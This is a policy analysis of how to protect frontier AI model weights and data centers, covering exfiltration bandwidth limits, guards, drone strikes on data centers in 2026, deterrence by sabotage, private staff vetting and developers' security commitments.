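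At one megabit a second, stealing the weights would take 185 days, but the theft could easily finish before anyone noticed, given how long advanced intruders tend to stay hidden. A thief who accepted a less precise copy, with 4 bits for each weight instead of 16, would need only 46 days. At 25 kilobits a second, even that copy would take five years, and by then the model would probably be obsolete.

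RAND's experts argued heatedly about such bandwidth limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The two sides may have had different uses in mind. If a token takes about 4 bytes, 25 kilobits a second carries about 800 tokens a second. A small research team could manage with that, but at 50 tokens a second per person, it would serve only 16 people at once.

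The limit seems to apply to each protected system, so a developer could serve more people by setting up more systems, each with its own copy of the weights. But a hacker who got into ten of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each and have them all in two years instead of 20. The developer would also have more places to guard.

Strict limits on outgoing network speed make physical theft more attractive. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second can copy the whole model in 33 minutes. An open gigabit connection takes eight times as long, but the thief has little reason to come to the building when he can use it from home. If the network is limited to one megabit a second, the drive is 8,000 times faster. A hacker who has broken into the system and a bribed employee then both need to get the copy out through a door, where a guard who searches people as they leave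 can stop it.

A limit on network speed therefore turns some of the cyber and insider risk into physical risk, a shift the formula above doesn't capture. It does this only for weights, since at one megabit a second Ding's 2,000 pages would still have taken less than half an hour to send.

Some of the technical defenses that specialists rank above guards, such as confidential computing, also depend on guards. RAND reported in 2024 that the versions of confidential computing available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. A developer that relied on such a version in a poorly guarded hall would still be exposed to attackers who could reach the machines.

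## Whether the threat is quiet theft or armed attack and sabotage

Much of the disagreement about guards comes from people picturing different attackers. Those who argue against spending more on guards assume that the attacker wants a copy of the weights. But a state that wants to stop a rival's AI project has no use for a copy. It may prefer to wreck the chips, and in wartime it may not care about keeping the attack secret.

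RAND's security levels deal only with theft. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues tie the choice of building rules to whether the developer also fears sabotage. They expect states to have strong reasons to acquire the models of a developer close to automating AI research, or to stop rivals from having them.

Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival. If the rival steals the newest weights, it catches up for the moment, but the developer keeps working at full speed on its next model. If the rival wrecks the developer's main site, it gains no model but may delay the developer by six months or more, which is how long some data centers hit in 2026 have stayed offline. Theft therefore makes more sense for a rival that mainly lacks a good model, while a rival that mainly fears the developer's next model has more reason to choose sabotage.

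Unlike a thief, a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out of the site, so guards have to stop him on his way in, and searching people when they arrive matters more than searching them when they leave. Against sabotage, guards also have to protect everything the site needs to keep running, which usually takes up a much larger area than the room with the weights.

### Why a state might avoid force

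RAND distinguishes an armed break-in, where a trained team enters a site and uses violence if necessary, from a military takeover, where soldiers seize it. Capable states could do either, and RAND thinks a few exceptionally large criminal organizations could also manage a takeover. States hold back mainly because of the consequences.

An armed break-in is much riskier for a state than sneaking in. The state doesn't want its agents arrested, so a raid that goes wrong can escalate quickly. It is also easier to trace, because few organizations can train and equip such a team. Investigators would have little trouble identifying who was behind a takeover, and RAND expects one to provoke significant retaliation.

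This argument is good in peacetime but much weaker once two states are at war, because the victim is already retaliating and the attacker may be willing to announce what it did. Every 2026 data center strike described below took place in a war that had already begun.

RAND also assumes that the attacker is foreign. It warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

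### A robbery, a coup and a nuclear plant

RAND illustrates the two kinds of armed attack with three cases, none of which involved AI.

The first is a 2007 robbery at a Chicago data center. The attackers incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. A larger guard force could well have changed the outcome, since the robbers had to overcome only one man and the earlier break-ins had given the owner plenty of warning.

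The robbers seem to have wanted the hardware, so the case is weak evidence about who would steal weights. But they took machines that store data, and a thief after weights might need nothing more if the drives were unencrypted. The case is also somewhat at odds with RAND's low score for armed break-ins by criminals, though that score allows for an occasional success. RAND's only example of an armed break-in seems to have been carried out by ordinary robbers, and none of its examples involves a state raiding a building to steal data.

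In the second case, soldiers broke into data centers across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND cites a Reuters investigation of how the army took control of the telecoms sector to spy on citizens. The soldiers were not after an AI model. More guards would probably have made no difference, because private guards are unlikely to fight their own country's army and would lose if they did. The case is therefore more relevant to a developer's choice of country than to its choice of guards.

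The third case is the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops seized in March 2022. RAND cites it as a precedent for foreign military attacks on frontier models if the models gain strategic importance. The seizure shows that an army will take a guarded and very dangerous site during an invasion. But the plant stood in territory that Russia was trying to occupy, and Russia could use its electricity only by holding the plant. An army that wanted weights would need to hold a data center just long enough to remove the drives. Only Ukraine's army could have kept the Russians out of the plant, so a few dozen more guards would not have stopped them.

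### Strikes on data centers in 2026

Until recently, most writing on the security of AI data centers concerned cyberattacks. In *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America, Lee (2025) made physical access one of six layers of security, but the four common attacks she listed for data centers were all cyberattacks. Six months later, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

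The strikes began in early March 2026, just after the United States and Israel started bombing Iran. Drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby. Fires and the water used to put them out added to the structural damage. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* called this one of the first times that military action had directly hit a major global cloud provider.

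The harm from Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers turned out to be much worse than it first seemed. In March, AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localized. In April, a second group of data centers in Bahrain failed, which took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. In September, the company announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

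Similar attacks followed in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

| Target | When (2026) | Damage | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain | March | Fire, structural and water damage, with permanent loss of some data | Iran |
| MiroHost's data center in Kyiv | September 23 | Site destroyed, with about one customer in 20 affected | Russia |
| Other data centers in Kyiv | September and October | Trouble at several Ukrainian internet and hosting companies | Russia |
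| Three Yandex data centers in Russia | October | Outages, damaged AI equipment and loss of 2.84 percent of customers' data | Ukraine |
| Sberbank's data center in Balakovo, Russia | October | The bank confirmed the attack but said that all its services were working | Ukraine |
| A data center in Dnipro, Ukraine | December 2 | Extent unknown | Russia |

The figures for MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, come from Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian summary of his article in Scientific American. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* gives the loss at Yandex, Russia's largest search company, and CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists the Russian strikes on the other Kyiv sites and Dnipro. Some targets were large, including a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga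 hit in the second Ukrainian strike in two days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

None of these attackers is known to have tried to take data. Russia's defense ministry claimed that the Dnipro site helped Ukraine's forces process intelligence and satellite images, and it gave similar reasons for the strikes in Kyiv. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). They said the site provided intelligence support to the US military (Cumhuriyet, *İran'dan Amazon'un Bahreyn'deki veri merkezine saldırı*). All these accounts of military use come from the attackers, who had an interest in presenting the sites as legitimate targets.

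More guards would not have prevented any of the strikes. AP notes that Amazon's guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep out intruders and can't defend against missiles. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Stokel-Walker that most security standards for data centers also focus on restricting physical access.

Guards have work to do after a strike. When MiroHost's president reached his data center in Kyiv, he found police around the block and fire engines at the scene, while his employees were in a shelter elsewhere. At a site with frontier weights, someone would have to control who enters the damaged building and account for every drive until the developer has removed or destroyed it. A site can stay damaged for months. More than six months after the March strikes, Amazon had restored only five services at each of its two worst-hit locations, with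 more than 130 still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times.

The strikes also affect where companies build. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a vast AI complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it hadn't signed a lease. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared the data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting two is enough to frighten off the rest. But Amazon and Microsoft still plan to open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026.

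### Air defense and stronger buildings

Since guards can't stop a drone, owners and governments are looking for other defenses. UAE officials have raised the possibility of building data centers underground and placing drone defenses nearby, according to Hindustan Times. In October, Russia's digital ministry recommended drone nets, jamming equipment, camouflage and in some cases underground construction, according to TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* (2026). The ministry sorts data centers into strategic, economic and corporate sites, and the strategic ones will presumably get the strongest protection. This resembles the grading of nuclear material, except that the Russian grades appear to depend more on a site's importance than on how useful its contents would be to a thief.

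An investment director named Roman Chustuzian defended the expense to the newspaper Kommersant. In his view, adding 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a site is nothing beside losing 87 percent of its value and months of operation. But the comparison leaves out how likely the loss is. Counting only the site's value, the extra spending pays for itself if:

**reduction in the chance of the loss × 87 percent > 5 to 10 percent**

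The protection must therefore cut the chance of such a loss by about 6 to 11 percentage points over the life of the site. A reduction of that size seems plausible for a large Russian data center within reach of Ukrainian drones. It seems much less plausible for one in Iowa, unless the United States goes to war with a country that can strike the site.

The sums are also far larger than anything a developer would spend on guards. The servers and infrastructure for each gigawatt of AI capacity cost at least $50 billion, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times, and 5 percent of that is $2.5 billion. Ten armed responders at a nuclear power plant cost $5.6 million a year, as calculated earlier, so $2.5 billion would pay for them for more than 400 years. The percentage for an AI site is probably lower, because most of the price is for chips and a stronger roof costs the same whatever is under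 it.

A company can build screens and install equipment to detect drones, but it generally may not jam them or shoot them down without official permission. The case for state protection is much stronger against drones than for guards at the door, because the state controls the airspace, while a private firm can supply competent armed guards.

### Spare capacity and the number of copies

MiroHost lost its building but kept about 95 percent of its customers online, because it had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia in case of an attack. Yandex says customers who used its backup tools lost nothing, and it has since switched on backups for all new virtual machines. Spare capacity seems to have limited the harm from these strikes more than any other defense.

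But the spare capacity has to be far enough away to escape the same damage. Each Amazon region has at least three separate zones within 100 kilometers of one another. This works well against a fire or a power cut, but in Bahrain the damage spread across several zones and exceeded what the system was designed to withstand. Amazon said most customers had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent.

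Each spare copy of model weights makes the developer less likely to lose the weights but makes theft more likely, a conflict that an ordinary bank or shop hardly has to consider. If each site independently had a 10 percent chance of destruction and a 2 percent chance of theft, keeping copies at two sites instead of one would lower the chance of losing every copy to destruction from 10 percent to 1 percent, but raise the chance of at least one theft from 2 percent to about 4 percent.

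| Sites with a copy | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 2 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 5.9 percent |
| 5 | 0.001 percent | 9.6 percent |

A second copy removes most of the risk of losing the weights. Copies beyond the third provide almost no further protection against loss, but they keep increasing the risk of theft. A developer that fears theft far more than destruction might stop at two. Copies are less independent in practice than in the table, as the Bahrain case showed, so the distance between them matters more than how many there are.

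A backup that nobody uses can also be much safer than a working copy, because the developer can encrypt it, keep the keys somewhere else and lock the drive in a safe. This protects the weights from destruction very cheaply, but it doesn't replace the chips, which a saboteur would probably target. A developer with a complete backup but no working data center still can't train its next model, and a spare AI site costs billions of dollars.

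### Sabotage as a strategy between rivals

None of the strikes in 2026 seems to have been an attempt to hold back a rival's AI program, but some writers expect such attempts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no great power would sit by while another built an AI far more capable than people. Rivals would have reason to sabotage the project because its owner might come to dominate everyone else if it succeeded, and everyone might suffer if the owner lost control of the AI.

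Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to respond with anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think that sabotage is fairly easy and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They want governments to make the threat more stable, for example by agreeing on what would trigger it and by building data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

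Their strategy also calls for keeping weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which requires good protection against theft. But the deterrent works only if rival states can still disrupt the site, and a rival that saw a data center being built to withstand any sabotage might attack before it was finished. If MAIM is right, the best-guarded site is therefore not always the safest. Harris and Harris have similar fears but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that sites should be much stronger.

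Critics doubt the threat would work as intended. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that states can't see each other's progress clearly enough or sabotage it reliably enough to deter one another. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, warned in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments watching chips and data centers may miss a breakthrough in methods, or may attack because of a false alarm.

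The strikes of 2026 partly support both sides. They show that drones can put a large commercial data center out of service for months, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would expect. But Sberbank and MiroHost kept most or all of their services running, which fits Wildeford's doubts that sabotage is reliable. An AI developer would probably find it harder than a bank to carry on elsewhere, because it needs so many scarce chips in one place. The strikes provide almost no evidence on whether a nuclear power would bomb another's data centers in peacetime to slow its research, which is the hardest question. RAND's points about cost and retaliation apply fully to such an attack. A covert cyberattack, which guards at the gate would not stop, seems a much more likely first step.

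### Matching the defense to the attacker

Sabotage can come from an individual or a small group as well as from a military, and against these smaller attackers more guards and a faster response could decide the outcome. In 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia and hoped to knock out much of the internet. A member of the public had reported his online posts, and an undercover FBI employee supplied him with fake explosives. He received a ten-year prison sentence. He never got near the building, but its guards would have been the last defense if nobody had reported him.

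The threats sort roughly as follows.

| Threat | Main defense | What guards can add |
|---|---|---|
| Robbers or spies who enter to take drives | Early detection, strong doors, a fast armed response and encryption | They can stop the thieves before they leave |
| A small team of saboteurs | The same, with police and intelligence work beforehand | They have to stop the team on its way in |
| Drones and missiles | Air defense, stronger buildings and distant spare capacity | They can secure the site afterwards |
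| A foreign army | National defense and the threat of retaliation | They can buy a few minutes |
| The host country's own government | Keeping the weights in another country | Almost nothing |

Only the first two rows describe good reasons for a larger guard force, and they don't require soldiers. The rules for American nuclear power plants set a similar limit, leaving defense against enemy states to the government.

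The few minutes in the fourth row may matter more at a data center than at a nuclear plant, because a developer can erase model weights during an attack, while a plant operator cannot destroy plutonium in that time. The developer can destroy the keys to its encrypted drives in seconds and cut the power, which soon clears the working copy from the chips' memory. The attackers would then capture expensive hardware but no model. The developer would still have the weights if it kept an encrypted backup in another region and stored the backup's keys at a third location.

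Shutting down the model in response to an alarm works only if someone on site has the authority to do it and is willing to interrupt a service worth millions of dollars a day when the alarm may be false. A saboteur might also get the guards to stop the model by staging a convincing attack. A developer that fears theft most should let the shift commander decide alone. One that mainly fears sabotage might require a second person's approval, even though the delay would help a thief.

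## Whether private vetting can replace government clearances

A shift commander, door guard, or engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service could do more harm than most intruders. Governments reduce this risk with security clearances, which private companies can't grant. The SL5 Task Force has designed a private substitute, the Sensitivity Levels (SenL), but isn't sure it is good enough.

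### What a clearance adds

A US clearance is a government decision that someone may see classified information. Applicants fill in the SF-86, a long form about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past, and federal investigators check the answers. An official called an adjudicator then decides, using 13 national guidelines. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, summarizes them. The table groups the guidelines and gives some of the guide's examples. The last column is an estimate of what an employer could check without the government.

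| Guidelines | Examples of a concern | What an employer could check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, outside activities | Sympathy for people involved in espionage, close foreign contacts, use of a foreign passport | Little beyond public sources and what the applicant and his references say |
| Personal conduct, criminal conduct | Lying on a security form, credible evidence of a crime even without a conviction | Court records and past employers |
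| Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unexplained wealth, unfiled taxes | Credit reports, and whatever else the applicant agrees to hand over |
| Sexual behavior, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions | Behavior that invites blackmail, drinking at work, refusing treatment | Drug tests, and medical questions within the limits of disability law |
| Handling protected information, use of information technology | Keeping secrets on an unauthorized device | Its own computer logs, often in great detail |

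No single concern automatically disqualifies an applicant for a government clearance. Adjudicators weigh everything they know about the applicant, including how recent and serious the conduct was and whether someone could use it as leverage. Someone who fell into debt after a medical emergency and is paying it off may well get a clearance. But adjudicators must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. A developer competing to hire an engineer has an incentive to resolve doubt in the engineer's favor, so its security staff would need the power to reject people whom the research managers want.

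The government's largest advantage, shown in the first row of the table, is that a counterintelligence agency may already know something about the people who sent a foreign agent. Private vetting has less to go on, because an agent whom a foreign service has prepared for years will have a clean credit report and friendly references. RAND's experts estimated that the most capable states have a better than 80 percent chance of getting an agent hired at a weakly protected company.

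Legal penalties also help the government deter applicants from lying. Lying on the SF-86, the clearance questionnaire, is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, while an applicant who lies to a private employer usually loses only the job. After granting a clearance, the government keeps running automated checks for new information, such as an arrest.

Some agencies also require a polygraph test. Federal law bars most private employers from using one, but it exempts security firms hiring guards to protect certain sites and proprietary information. A guard contractor could therefore test its applicants, but the developer could not test its engineers. The test's value is doubtful, since Ana Montes passed one while spying for Cuba. She and Robert Hanssen both held clearances, so private vetting could match the government's and still miss a spy.

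### The five sensitivity levels

In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to assign every position a level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. Vetting at every level starts with a "Private SF-86", which is modeled on the government's form but limited to sources a company may lawfully use.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
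|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Private SF-86 and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard secrecy agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | Like SenL-1 | Like SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Stricter than SenL-2 | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the employee and his references | Stricter than SenL-3 | Also accepting dual authorization and giving notice of travel |
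| SenL-5 | Like SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of how he uses the compartmented systems | Also special rules for custodians of the weights and restrictions after leaving |

The draft leaves the full definitions and the grounds for rejecting someone to a separate SenL framework, dated November 2025.

Routine screening every 13 months at SenL-5 offers only a little more protection than screening every 18 months at SenL-1. If an employee gets into trouble on a random day, the next routine screening is on average six and a half months away at SenL-5 and nine months away at SenL-1. Interviews and monitoring therefore have to provide most of the extra protection at SenL-5. Monitoring can also trigger a new screening immediately.

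Vetting forms also create a risk, because a file of employees' debts and foreign relatives would be very useful to someone trying to recruit an insider. Even the US government failed to keep its clearance files safe. A developer should keep its vetting files off its ordinary network and delete what it no longer needs.

### Guards, technicians and cleaners

Anyone without SenL-5 needs an escort in a Red Zone, where two authorized people must always be present. Governments have similar rules. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires a clearance and a briefing for anyone who enters a Top Secret area unescorted.

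If the zone must never be empty, keeping two people in it around the clock takes about ten SenL-5 holders. A visiting technician doesn't count as an authorized person, so each repair involves at least three people: the technician and two escorts. Eight one-hour repairs a day would take only 16 hours of the escorts' time, or just under three full-time jobs, and the two people already in the zone could do much of the escorting.

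Finding escorts who understand the work is harder. *Two-Person Rule*, a US Army course text on guarding nuclear and chemical weapons, says that each person should be able to detect a mistake or unauthorized act. A guard with no technical training could stop a technician from pocketing a drive but would probably not notice him installing a doctored network card. RAND (2024) cites a report that a mechanic helped start the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program by plugging in a USB device. When someone opens a machine, at least one escort should be an engineer.

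Cleaners are easier to deal with, because SenL-5 staff can clean the zone themselves. RAND warns that any service with access to a room containing sensitive equipment gives an attacker a way in, even if the service is unrelated to the equipment. It also lists discarded storage devices as an easy, low-risk source of data, so cleared staff should destroy old drives before anyone takes out the trash.

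The draft doesn't assign guards to a level. A 1987 Defense Department rule in *Title 32* of the federal regulations counted people as having access to classified information if they were in a place that held it and nothing prevented them from learning it. By that test, a guard outside the mantrap has no access. But nobody can learn a model's weights by looking at them, and a corrupt guard could do great harm by letting someone else in. A guard who operates the mantrap or watches the alarms controls security-critical infrastructure, so he seems to belong at a high level even if he never goes inside.

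A developer could manage to vet all 28 guards in the earlier staffing example to SenL-5. If a quarter of them left each year, it would have to vet seven replacements a year. But it could no longer fill a shift with any guard the guard company had available that night, so it would need a few spare guards vetted to the same level.

### How sure the Task Force is

In its *Security Architecture Overview*, the SL5 Task Force calls the private vetting scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited, and the Task Force lists as an open question whether it is sufficient for SL5 without government involvement.

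The March draft set out the SenL scheme and added that organizations might need government help. The control as revised in June 2026, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, describes two paths and puts a formal government partnership first. The Task Force expects this partnership to give the strongest assurance, but the path requires the government's participation and perhaps new legal authority. The second path is SenL, which a company can use alone, though the Task Force thinks it would benefit greatly from information the government shares.

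There is a reasonable case for relying on private vetting. An employer sees its staff every day and can record every command they type on its systems. It can also reassign someone on a suspicion too weak to justify revoking a clearance. These measures may protect against an employee who becomes greedy or resentful after years in the job better than a government investigation from before he was hired.

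Private vetting works much less well against a planted agent, who can behave perfectly until he is needed. Monitoring might catch him when he acts, but that is too late if he has already copied the weights. Private vetting therefore seems good enough for most employees and weakest for the few who could take or release the weights with little help. Nevo listed personnel security among the needs his government-led program would address.

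### Foreign employees, offices abroad and state law

With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get a US clearance. Many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, so a developer that required clearances for all its research would lose some of its best people. SenL doesn't require US citizenship, but the Task Force hasn't settled how to screen foreign citizens or staff at offices abroad to an equivalent standard. An investigator may be unable to get reliable records from a country whose government wants the weights, and that government could learn whom to approach from the request for records.

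Citizenship is also an unreliable measure of risk. RAND cites a report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families. An American whose parents live where a hostile government could harm them may be easier to threaten than a foreigner whose relatives all live in the United States. The guideline on foreign influence covers this kind of pressure, but only a government can do much to protect the relatives.

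A developer can't legally reject every applicant it considers a risk. U.S. federal law generally forbids employers to reject refugees and many permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. Employers also generally can't reject people because of the country they come from. Offices abroad must follow local laws too. In the European Union, for example, a private employer may use criminal records only where the law specifically allows it.

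State law limits both vetting and monitoring, and the SL5 Task Force names California and Illinois as places where monitoring may not be feasible. California matters most, because several leading developers have their headquarters there:

- Adjudicators may consider credible evidence of a crime without a conviction, but California employers generally may not ask about arrests that led to none.
- An investigator hired by a California employer generally may not report convictions more than seven years old, unless a government regulator requires the check.
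- California doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so the restrictions on departing SenL-5 staff may amount to little more than a duty of secrecy.
- Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which a mantrap might use, and lets people sue over violations.

None of these laws rules out private vetting. A developer can put its Red Zones in a state with looser laws, though researchers in a San Francisco office would still be under California law. Several of the limits also have exceptions for checks that the government requires, so a short federal rule requiring checks might strengthen private vetting more than a longer questionnaire would.

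### Ways to get government checks

A company normally gets clearances for its staff through classified work. A government agency or cleared contractor that needs the company for this work must sponsor it, and the company then signs a security agreement with the government. FISWG's *Industrial Security Standard Practices and Procedures* (2024), a sample manual for contractors, opens with an executive's statement that the company has signed such an agreement with the Defense Department to get access to classified information.

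Getting clearances through a government contract fits frontier AI poorly. The government clears only the people who need classified information for the contract, and ordinary commercial weights aren't classified. A developer that ran a classified version of its model for the Pentagon could get clearances for the staff and guards around that version, but couldn't use the contract to clear everyone at its other data centers. The government also examines foreign ownership and influence, which could complicate the process for a developer with large investors abroad.

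Another problem is that Top Secret clearances have often taken more than six months, which is all the time the Task Force allows for switching to SL5. Agencies can let people start work after a preliminary decision, and the SL5 draft also permits provisional access with extra safeguards. But a developer would do better to start vetting its likely custodians and guards well before it needs them.

American nuclear power plants offer a more promising model. Their owners decide who may enter without an escort, and most of their staff have no clearance. But Congress requires the owners to send the FBI the fingerprints of everyone with unescorted access for a criminal records check. A similar law for AI sites could add a search of counterintelligence files. The government could answer only yes or no, to protect its sources. A rejected employee might then never learn why, so the law would need to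 provide a way to appeal.

### How many people need access

Better vetting lowers the chance that any one person is disloyal. A developer can also reduce its risk by giving fewer people access to the weights. Some experts whom RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer aggressively cuts the number of people authorized to access them, for example to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

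Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for a foreign service, independently of the others.

| People with access | Chance of at least one spy | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 percent | 0.02 percent |
| 50 | 4.9 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 200 | 18 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent | 26 percent |

On these invented figures, cutting access from 200 people to 20 reduces the chance of at least one spy about as much as making the vetting ten times better. Few people would expect even a government clearance to be ten times better than a careful private check, so the experts who wanted very few people to have access had a strong argument.

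The last column shows why two-person integrity is valuable in a small group, which is unlikely to contain a second spy to help the first. Two-person integrity is much less reassuring in a group of 1,000. The real chance of two spies is higher than the table shows, because an intelligence service that has recruited one employee can ask him which colleague to approach next. But the two spies would also have to be on duty together. The SL5 draft repeats advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology to consider rotating the people who approve sensitive actions, so that two conspirators can't count on being paired.

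RAND thought that restricted interfaces could greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity. A researcher can send a model prompts, or submit data for further training, through a system that returns results but never the weights. The SL5 draft goes further by banning interactive programming inside the Weight Enclaves, where all code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs. This slows research, and the developer has to trust the insiders who approve the code, but there can be far fewer of them than researchers.

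The draft's escort rule undoes part of this gain. Red Zones include every room with access to the wider SL5 network, so 200 researchers who never touch the weights would each need SenL-5 or a constant escort. If one escort could watch five researchers, they would need 40 escorts on duty. If all 200 got SenL-5 instead, the top level would no longer be a small group of custodians. The June wording on screening covers only unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, which may be a step toward a narrower rule, but the *Security Architecture Overview* still requires SenL-5 for all Red Zones. A lower level for the research rooms would be more practical, but it would increase the risk that research methods leak.

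Guards also increase the number of people to count. The 28 guards and the ten people needed to keep two in the zone total 38, which is more than most people would call the low tens. But if the weights are encrypted and the guards have no logins or keys, they can protect the building without being able to read the files. The developer could then keep its list of people with real access to 20 or 30 names, which the government could much more easily agree to check.

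## What developers and governments have committed to

Developers have published a good deal about how they protect model weights, but little of it concerns guards. Some of their statements describe measures already in place, while others set goals or recommend steps that the company won't promise to take alone.

### Anthropic's plans for its own data centers

On October 19, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, added goals for "datacenter physical security" to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets. It said that physical security matters more as it builds its own data centers. Anthropic has to decide how many guards to hire and what they carry at its own sites, whereas a cloud provider generally makes those decisions at the sites it runs.

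The new goals are part of a longer list of security improvements, "a strong majority" of which Anthropic aims to achieve by July 1, 2027. If three of 30 items concerned guards and fences, the company could skip all three and still complete 90 percent of the list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which governs the roadmap, describes such goals as "not hard commitments". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objected less to the goals than to the rest of the policy, because he thought even its supposed commitments weren't commitments.

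Public goals still have some value because companies have to report on them. In October, Anthropic disclosed that it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security practices but had not focused on matching physical controls, "in favor of other work". Few outsiders would have learned this if the goal had been private.

The prototype was meant to test work on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. If those systems hold frontier weights, physical theft will become relatively more attractive, so the company would need the missing physical controls soon after isolating them.

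Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its models could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. The SL5 Task Force expects foreign states to want the weights most at this stage, which could come months before the July deadline. If reaching SL4 takes as long as Harris and Harris were told, a developer that started in October 2026 would finish between April and October 2028.

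### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that its current protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), should secure model weights against most attackers, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. It excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. It said that defending against these would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

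In August 2026, Anthropic again excluded states from the attackers its security is meant to stop, and said that no frontier developer could currently stop them, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic has some interest in saying that its rivals are no better protected, but Nevo and RAND had reached similar conclusions about SL5 without that motive.

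Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is aimed at roughly the attackers that RAND classes as OC3, except some insiders. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop those insiders too, so Anthropic doesn't claim to meet all of it.

In May 2025, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that its policy doesn't claim to protect against. According to Anthropic's history of its changes, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It then excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition doesn't make clear whether physical access counts or only the ability to log in. If physical access counts, Anthropic doesn't claim to protect against a cloud provider's technicians and some of its guards. Otherwise, the claim covers them, and Anthropic has to rely on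 the provider to vet and watch them.

Anthropic does name a RAND level, but as a recommendation to the industry. It thinks security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would probably be necessary for two kinds of model:

- models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons;
- models that could automate the work of large research teams.

Anthropic says it can't promise to follow these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. It has promised to follow them only in some cases where it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if one developer stops to improve its defenses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protection will set the pace of development. This argument is fair when applied to pausing research but weak when applied to guards, because the guards in the earlier staffing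 example would cost a developer little and need not delay any research.

SL4, which doesn't call for armed guards, seems too low for Anthropic's stated aim. For models that automate research, the company wants developers to show that theft won't help even teams backed by "top-tier states". On RAND's scale, this aim calls for SL5, because a model that could automate AI research would surely be among those states' top priorities. The requirements could change, however, because Anthropic would adjust them to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible international safety regime.

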